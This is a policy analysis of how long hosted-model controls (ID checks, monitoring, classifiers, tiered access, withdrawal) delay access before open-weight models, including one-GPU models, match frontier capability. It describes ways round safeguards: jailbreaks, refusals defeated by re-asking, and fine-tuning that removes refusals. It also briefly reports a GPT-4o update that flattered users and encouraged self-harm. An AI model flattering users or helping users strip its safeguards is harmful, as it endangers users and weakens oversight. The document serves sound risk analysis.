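# How much time controls on hosted AI models buy before open models run the same capability locally

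## What hosted access controls do, and what it takes to run a model at home

A large language model produces text, code and actions by running text through billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish weights for anyone to download. A company that hosts a model can find out who its customers are, monitor what they do with it and cut off their access, but it can't do any of this to someone running a downloaded copy. So how long these controls limit access to a capability depends on how soon a downloadable model has the same capability, and on how much hardware that model needs.

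The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to AI models. At the most restricted level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At higher levels, people can use it through an app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, which are the model's learned parameters, and the model is a hosted model. A frontier hosted model is one of the most capable at a given date. An open-weight model offers more access, because anyone can download its weights, run them and change them. Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, since their developers keep back the training code and data, but nobody needs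 those to run the model.

### The controls on a hosted model

API gatekeeping is the control a developer has over a model's use because the model runs on its servers. It starts with identifying the customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the July 2026 policy as covering only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned.

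Developers can also monitor for misuse across many requests, because every request to a hosted model passes through their machines. One request for help with code may look innocent, and a pattern only appears across a few hundred of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to models of that class for 30 days, including from business customers.

Refusals apply to individual requests. Developers train their models to decline harmful ones, but users look for wordings that get round the training, known as jailbreaks. Developers therefore also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check the traffic and step in before the main model answers. If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as suspected distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic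 reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch. It also paid outsiders to attack the system, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not think it can rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that monitoring catches the attacker first, so the classifiers depend on the other controls.

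When a developer catches someone through monitoring, it can ban their account. Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban include repeated breaches of its usage policy and signing up from an unsupported country. A banned user can try again under another name, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the developer checks identity.

Tiered access uses the same controls to give vetted users more than the public gets. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the tiers handle a known flaw in React, a widely used web framework. When asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user vetted under the company's Trusted Access programme, the same model wrote the exploit and documented it. It refused to run the exploit against a live target even for the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber,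 which is open to a smaller group, went ahead. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's top tier, Claude Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In both cases, vetted users mostly gain permission to use abilities that are already in the public model's weights.

OpenAI has continued this approach. In November 2026 it introduced a security model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, through its Daybreak programme, whose members must provide identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI acknowledges on the sign-up page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

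A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said it was disabling both models for all its customers. It did so because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the order. The episode is good evidence that withdrawal works, even for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it is rather poor evidence for identity checks, since a developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign can identify criminals only by what they type.

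The controls are imperfect, so a patient or well-disguised user may get some restricted output from a hosted model on the day it launches. Still, each control gives the developer a chance to notice and respond.

### What ends with a download

AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, and with it the ability to check users' identities or limit them to different tiers of access. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but users can choose not to run them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), users can also retrain their copy for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent with access to tools, and pass the result on, all without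 the developer knowing.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it remains when someone runs the model at home, but it is a weak safeguard. When AISI ran hacking tasks on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, mostly when the task was to reverse-engineer software. The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Fine-tuning can remove refusals more thoroughly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

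A sturdier option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering markedly reduced what some models knew about biological risks, but that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did not work. They leave open whether filtering would work for hacking. The difficulty there is that fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require knowing how to find it.

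Of the controls a company has over a hosted model, the ability to withdraw it is the one most completely lost when the weights are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies people already had. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get open weights, can delist a model. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual bad actors, but anyone determined can get a copy from someone who saved or rehosted it.

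Copies also spread quickly. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user or automated system can download a model many times. The page also listed 37 compressed versions, which anyone trying to recall the model would also have to track down.

Open models have some partial substitutes for hosted controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified model to its source, though both are harder to maintain once users have the weights. It also suggests that developers infer how people misuse downloaded models from the abuse they see on comparable hosted ones, which is sensible because no one can see much of that misuse directly.

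The permanence of a weight release also has benefits. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends no patient data to anyone, and no company or government can switch the model off. Researchers can also study the model's internals. These benefits and the developer's loss of control both result from users having their own copies of the weights, so a developer cannot publish weights without losing control.

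### Fitting a model on one card

Developers can't control a model once they publish it, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer generally has to hold all the model's parameters in the memory of its graphics card (GPU), which does the arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Server cards have more, and people who can afford it can link many together.

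How much memory a model takes depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the computer stores each one. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the software rounds every parameter to the nearest of them. The model loses some quality and shrinks to a quarter of its size. Since a byte is 8 bits and a gigabyte is a billion bytes, the rule is:

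memory in GB ≈ (parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

A model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 32 × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 GB for its weights, which is half of the gaming card's memory. The largest models need more memory than the card has.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards to hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
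| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 350 GB | 11 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 44 |

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, slightly more than the model in the middle row, and would need 12 cards before counting working memory. Even with harsher rounding, a model of about this size is too large for one card. At a single bit per parameter, 700 billion parameters take up 87.5 GB, almost three cards' worth.

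A model needs working memory as well as room for its weights. As it reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put this store at about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and added 2 GB for the software that runs the model. For the weights, it assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the 0.5 bytes that 4 bits would take. On those assumptions, a 40-billion-parameter model takes up about 31 of the RTX 5090's 32 GB. Epoch AI therefore set the limit at 40 billion parameters for that card and 28 billion for the previous one, the 24 GB RTX 4090. A one-GPU model is an open-weight model that fits within such a limit.

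This limit is approximate. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens at a time, and Epoch AI estimates that their stored intermediate results then take up about 16 GB. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Some techniques shrink this store, though, so the true limit for long tasks probably lies between 25 billion and the earlier figure.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which greatly reduces computation but doesn't reduce memory use. Such a model divides much of its network into blocks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 31 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 15.5 GB, not the 1.5 GB that the active parameters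 would fill. Epoch AI notes that comparing models by total parameters puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they tend to perform worse than ordinary models of the same total size.

A hobbyist can run a model too large for their graphics card by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory and moving pieces onto the card as needed. These transfers make the model much slower. That may be tolerable for someone who has one question and can wait, but much less so for an agent that has to work through thousands of steps. Epoch AI judged that accepting slower or lower-quality output would bring home users only modestly closer to the frontier.

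### Three clocks

Suppose a frontier hosted model reaches some new level of ability, say at breaking into company networks. Three clocks start.

The any-size lag is the time until an open-weight model of any size matches the hosted model's capability. After that, the controls on the hosted model no longer hold back anyone who owns or can rent a rack of suitable hardware. The one-GPU lag is the time until an open-weight model that runs on one GPU reaches the same level, at which point a gaming computer is enough. Published estimates put both lags at months rather than many years.

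A third clock measures how long defenders take to get ready, and it runs independently of the other two. For hacking, getting ready means finding the flaws that the new models can find, writing fixes and getting them installed. Other threats call for other preparations. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best hosted models. More generally, the preparation window is the period when defenders can use a capability, or plan for it, but attackers cannot yet get it without controls. Tiered access can open the window early. Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model to a small group of defenders in April 2026, two months before it offered one to the public.

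How long hosted controls delay an attacker depends on the hardware the attacker is able and willing to use. For a criminal group with servers, the delay lasts for the any-size lag. For someone who has one gaming card and doesn't want to rent hardware, it lasts for the one-GPU lag. The delay helps defenders if they are ready by the time it ends. If they need two more years, the attacks that the controls held off can still happen, some months later than they would have without the controls.

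## How far open models of any size trail the best hosted models

To find out how far an open-weight model trails, take its score on some measure of general ability and look up when a hosted model first scored as high. For an open model released on date D with score S, the any-size lag is:

lag = D − (first date on which a hosted model scored S or more)

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this formula to the leading open models of the past two years. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Its lag was the 64 days since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first hosted model to score that high.

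Kimi's lag at release was 64 days. On December 3 Kimi was still the best open model, and the hosted score it had matched was 93 days old. This age is the standing lag, which grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then drops.

The lag grows between releases of new best open models and drops at each release. Lag measured at release therefore understates how far behind open models usually are. If a new best open model appears every P days and each one starts L days behind, the lag averages L + P/2 days over time.

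Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, at 148.22. The first hosted model to score at least that was OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, so the lag at release was 173 days. No open model did better until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on April 7, by which time the standing lag had reached 243 days. GLM-5.1 reduced it to 140 days.

The most relevant figure for judging what access controls achieve is the 243 days between the release of GPT-5, which scored 150.00, and that of GLM-5.1, the first open model to match it, at 150.85. Someone who wanted GPT-5's general ability without being monitored had to wait eight months, even though the open models at either end of that wait were only 5.7 and 4.6 months behind when they came out.

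### Putting many tests on one scale

Measuring how far open models trail over time requires a score that means the same thing in 2024 and in 2026. Within a few years, and sometimes within months, the best models get nearly everything right on an individual benchmark, the standard kind of test for AI models, and the test can no longer tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical framework that puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, even if the models haven't all taken the same tests.

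The approach resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams that people sit. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ attempts a question of difficulty δ, and its chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, and it rises towards one as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. A computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of models and their results. Two models with no test in common are still on the same scale, because other models have taken both sets of tests. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses this version, and fitted it to 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

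The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works in much the same way, except that each benchmark also has its own steepness, since a little extra ability raises scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks. Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain is as impressive from 140 as it is from 100.

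Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can change an existing model's score and therefore its measured lag. In the October 2025 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2, released that July, scored 134.84. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level ten months before Kimi K2's release. In the September 2026 data, Kimi K2 scores 140.58, and the first hosted model at that level is OpenAI's o1, released seven months before Kimi K2.

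Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, publishes two indices. The current version of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests change between versions, so the index is better for comparing new models than for comparisons across years. The Progress Index, which Raschka used, is meant for comparisons across years. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests.

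### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best hosted models by an average of three months since January 2023. Its detailed results put the average at 3.5 months, though anything from 1.1 to 5.3 months falls within the 90% interval. Epoch measured how long open models took to match the record scores of hosted models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap between their record scores at the same date averaged 7 ECI points.

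The lag varies widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best hosted model, and the gap didn't reopen until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best hosted models by an average of four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. This time it averaged the lag over every day in the period, so the figure includes how much the lag grew between releases.

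Raschka finds that several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind hosted models at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, is at the top of the range. Its weights came out on December 1, 2026, 175 days after Claude Fable 5, the first hosted model to reach Ergo's score.

Another way to measure the lag is to time how long open models take to match a particular hosted model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and does this for the hosted model that opened each one, using tests typical of the period. In the period of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, a DeepSeek-R1 update caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current period, that of agents,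 Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three periods are little evidence for that trend, and the six-month case doesn't fit it very well.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on a different kind of data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results for hosted and open models. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for hosted models, so a lead of 4.4 months means they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models do. Mozilla favours open models and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

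In Mozilla's fit, open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than hosted models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. A similar extrapolation has already failed. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which would have reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

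CAISI estimates longer lags. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released on June 16, similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### How eight points came to four months

Epoch AI also found that the top ECI score among hosted models has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap of early 2026 should take about 7 months to make up (8 ÷ 14 × 12), but Epoch AI's direct measurement gave a gap of four months.

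Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are estimates with margins of error of several points, so Epoch AI recalculates every model's score many times, each time using benchmark results drawn at random, with repeats, from the real set (a bootstrap). An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the hosted one in at least 5% of these draws, even if it loses in all the others.

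Some leniency is justified because a small change in score can shift the lag by months. In the data behind the May estimate, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. The plain formula puts it eight months behind, because GPT-5 was the first hosted model to score at least 149.94. The later refit raised GLM-5.1's score to 150.85, a change of less than one point and well within the error, and its lag fell to 4.6 months.

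But the 5% rule resolves nearly all uncertainty in the open model's favor. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the hosted model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months is the better central estimate, but four is also useful for planning because it is closer to the earliest time by which open models might have caught up.

The remaining difference, between six and seven months, is well within the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which converts to 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year. The conversion also assumes that hosted models improve steadily, but their record score rises in jumps. By September 1, 2026, according to Mozilla, the gap was down to 5 points, which would be about four months at the same rate. On Epoch AI's scores, though, the standing lag that day was six months, because GPT-5.4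 Pro had reached the level of Kimi K3, the best open model, in early March. The hosted record had risen by less than a point since April, so open models had narrowed the gap in points while the hosted score they had matched kept getting older.

### The choice of index

The lag of a single model can differ greatly from one index to another. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as it stood in June 2026. Here are the results for two open models, next to CAISI's and to what the formula gives on Epoch AI's September scores:

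| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 24, 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 16, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 months, level with GPT-5.4 |
| CAISI's tests | About 8 months | About 6 months, level with GPT-5.2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.5 months, first matched by GPT-5 | 6.9 months, first matched by Gemini 3 Pro |

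CAISI and Epoch AI roughly agree on the lag, and the Intelligence Index gives half as much or less. But the index doesn't always favour open models. For DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months, while Epoch AI's scores give 3.5. The estimates may differ partly because the index consists of tests that are hard for today's models. The earliest models all score so low on these tests, yaroslavvb warns, that their order is mostly noise.

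The lag also depends on which hosted models are included. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026. Measured to that date, Kimi K3 is 144 days behind GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive version of GPT-5.4, on Epoch AI's scores. Without OpenAI's Pro models, the first hosted model to match Kimi K3's score is GPT-5.5, and the lag is 95 days, the same as Raschka found on the other index.

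An overall score also averages over skills in which open models trail by different amounts. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, meaning the parts of a website that visitors see. The lag was zero by this ranking, which came from Arena, an evaluator that has developers vote on models' work without knowing which model made it. Mozilla lists the same result along with others less favorable to open models. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by a wide margin in professional knowledge work, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the lag in hacking.

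Heavy users tend to estimate a longer lag than the best rankings show. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Their reasons are that Anthropic has built better tools around its model and that high scores on public tests are easier to achieve than real ability.

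### Public and private tests

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data. Even if they don't, a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble those in the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and it warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short as a result. It's harder to prepare a model for a private benchmark because the testers don't publish the questions.

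Open models trail hosted models by more on private tests than on public ones. A 2026 comparison covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first hosted model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. Across about 110 of these crossings, open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

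CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same thing in a single model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, nearly eight weeks older than GLM-5.2, scored 44% on PortBench, so this test showed no sign of progress between the two. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it two months behind at most. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, a model from early February.

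Training for the test is probably only part of the explanation. PortBench is also harder, and an easy test can't show much of a gap. On one public set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and Opus 4.8 got 97.1%, but those scores are very weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

Other problems could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Some developers of hosted models also have access to private test problems that others can't see. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

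So 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high, but 4 to 6 is probably too low for work that a developer hasn't specifically trained a model to do. Much misuse is work like this. For example, someone who breaks into a company's network faces a set of machines and mistakes that no benchmark contains.

### Models that existed before their release

Every lag given so far is counted from a hosted model's release, but its developer has usually had the model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay for Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Some models are never released to the public. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that the leading companies may have reached a given score privately before any released model did.

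The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so an open model had overtaken Fable 5 by November 4 at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Adding the 114 days makes the wait 262 days, or more than eight and a half months.

The right count differs for attackers and defenders. An attacker who wanted a copy that nobody controlled had to wait the full 262 days. A defender could use only the part of that period after Anthropic granted access, which was about seven months for the small group that received Anthropic's first Mythos-class model in April and less than five months for everyone else.

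## How far models that fit one graphics card trail

The open models closest behind the hosted ones need a rack of hardware, so someone with only a gaming computer has to wait for a far smaller model to reach the same level. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this wait, the one-GPU lag, at 6 to 12 months. The small models of 2026 show a similar lag on public tests, but for practical work it is probably about a year.

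### Epoch AI's 2025 study

Developers publish so many small models that Epoch AI searched two public rankings for the best ones within its size limits. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and, later, 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Some of the progress in models run at home therefore came from switching to a card that could run larger models.

Epoch AI then compared these models with the best hosted ones on four measures. For each measure, it drew one straight line through the leading small models' scores over time and another through the leading hosted models' scores. The lag is the average number of months between the two lines.

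| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, which then included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Ratings from users who vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

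The top three figures agree closely, but they share questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. LMArena is the only separate measure, and it shows the longest lag.

However, the LMArena figure is an average over about two years, and the lag was shrinking. The ratings of small models rose by 125 points a year and those of the best hosted models by 80, so the gap narrowed by 45 points a year. At 80 points a year, a lag of 12.4 months corresponds to a gap of about 83 points. If that was the gap in the middle of the period, it would have fallen to 38 points a year later, in August 2025, which is a lag of just under six months. Individual models in Epoch AI's data are roughly consistent with this. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 came out on July 29, 2025, with a rating of 1,382. The first hosted model with a higher rating, OpenAI's o1, came out less than eight months earlier.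 So the 12-month end of Epoch AI's range was probably out of date by the time it was published, and all four measures pointed to a lag of roughly six to eight months.

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, came out 222 days, or 7.3 months, after the first hosted model to do as well on GPQA Diamond. EXAONE scored 74% and came out on July 15, 2025. The hosted model, o1, scored 75% and came out on December 5, 2024.

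EXAONE could have scored 11 points lower and still had the same lag, because no hosted model in Epoch AI's data had scored more than 62% before o1. But with two more points, or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond, it would have beaten o1. The first hosted model to do as well would then have been o3-mini, which scored 77% in January 2025, and the lag would have dropped to 5.5 months.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It also used developers' own scores for some models, but only when neither Artificial Analysis nor its own testers had a result. These scores tend to be slightly higher than other people's.

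### The best small models of 2026

By April 2026, the best models that fit one graphics card had caught up with GPT-5 running below its highest reasoning setting. Users can set how long GPT-5 reasons before it answers. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. Artificial Analysis published the comparison on April 13, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

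Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, which came next, scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of real software problems. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 73.4% for the faster Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 52.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% in November 2025, so all three models were at least four months behind, and possibly much more.

Two more one-GPU models came out in August 2026. Meta published Muse Glimmer 30B, and the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* gives instructions for running a 4-bit version at home. Alibaba published Qwen3.8 27B, the best one-GPU model so far on these measures. On August 17, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that its score equalled that of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's current models at the time. But at least one hosted model had reached that level before Luna. Qwen3.8 27B scored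 one point below GLM-5.2, and in yaroslavvb's June data, GPT-5.4 was the first hosted model to reach GLM-5.2's level. GPT-5.4 came out in early March, so the lag was about five and a half months.

| One-GPU model | Score | Earliest hosted match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Intelligence Index, 39 | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | About 8 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Intelligence Index, 42 | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | About 8 months |
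| Qwen3.5 27B | GPQA Diamond, 86% | Grok 4, July 2025 | About 9 months |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | GPQA Diamond, 83.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 16 to 17 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Intelligence Index, 52 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | About 5.5 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | GPQA Diamond, 89.2% | Some model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 12 months |

The scores of 42 and 52 come from different versions of the index, so each can be matched only to hosted models scored on the same version or a very similar one.

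The GPQA Diamond range for Qwen3.8 27B is wide because it comes from two bounds. No hosted model in Epoch AI's August 2025 data had scored above 87%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% in February 2026, so a hosted model must have passed 89.2% between those dates. The Muse Glimmer score comes from Qwen, a competitor, but it illustrates that the lag is for the best small model, not a typical one. The lag currently depends heavily on which models one team at Alibaba chooses to release openly.

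The estimate of five and a half months comes from one index, which gave GLM-5.2 a shorter lag than other measures did. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the older GPT-5.2, and on Epoch AI's index its first match was Gemini 3 Pro, which is older still. If Qwen3.8 27B is about as capable as GLM-5.2, these comparisons put its lag at 8.2 and 8.9 months. A reasonable estimate of the lag for models that fit one graphics card is therefore five and a half to nine months on public tests, counted at the small model's release.

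The lag has also grown since August. Inkling 2 Mini, a newer open model from the American company Thinking Machines, only ties with Qwen3.8 27B on the current version of the index. If no other model that fits one card has overtaken Qwen3.8 27B, such models were nine months behind hosted ones in early December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for the best open model of any size at about the same time. The two figures come from different indices, but the difference is large enough that a user with only one card probably waits several months longer than one who can run open models of any size.

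One forecast already looks badly wrong. In a mid-2026 talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that GLM-5.2's capability would fit on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, and called this conservative. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of it with about a twenty-eighth of the parameters. Osman was probably far too cautious, but the difference between the two models is probably also much larger than one point.

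### Knowledge questions and long tasks

The published scores don't show small models doing well on exam questions but failing when they have to act for hours. In Artificial Analysis' April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort.

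Both small models matched GPT-5's total score with a different mix of abilities, and they scored far below it on factual knowledge. The AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge subtracts marks for wrong answers, so a model that guesses can score below zero. GPT-5 scored −10 at both effort levels, while Gemma 4 31B scored −45 and Qwen3.5 27B scored −42.

Qwen's figures for Qwen3.8 27B allow a similar check against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 6.3 months before August 17. On tests where Opus 4.6 scored higher, the small model lagged by at least 6.3 months. On tests where Qwen3.8 27B scored higher, the lag was probably shorter, unless an older hosted model had done better than Opus.

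| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
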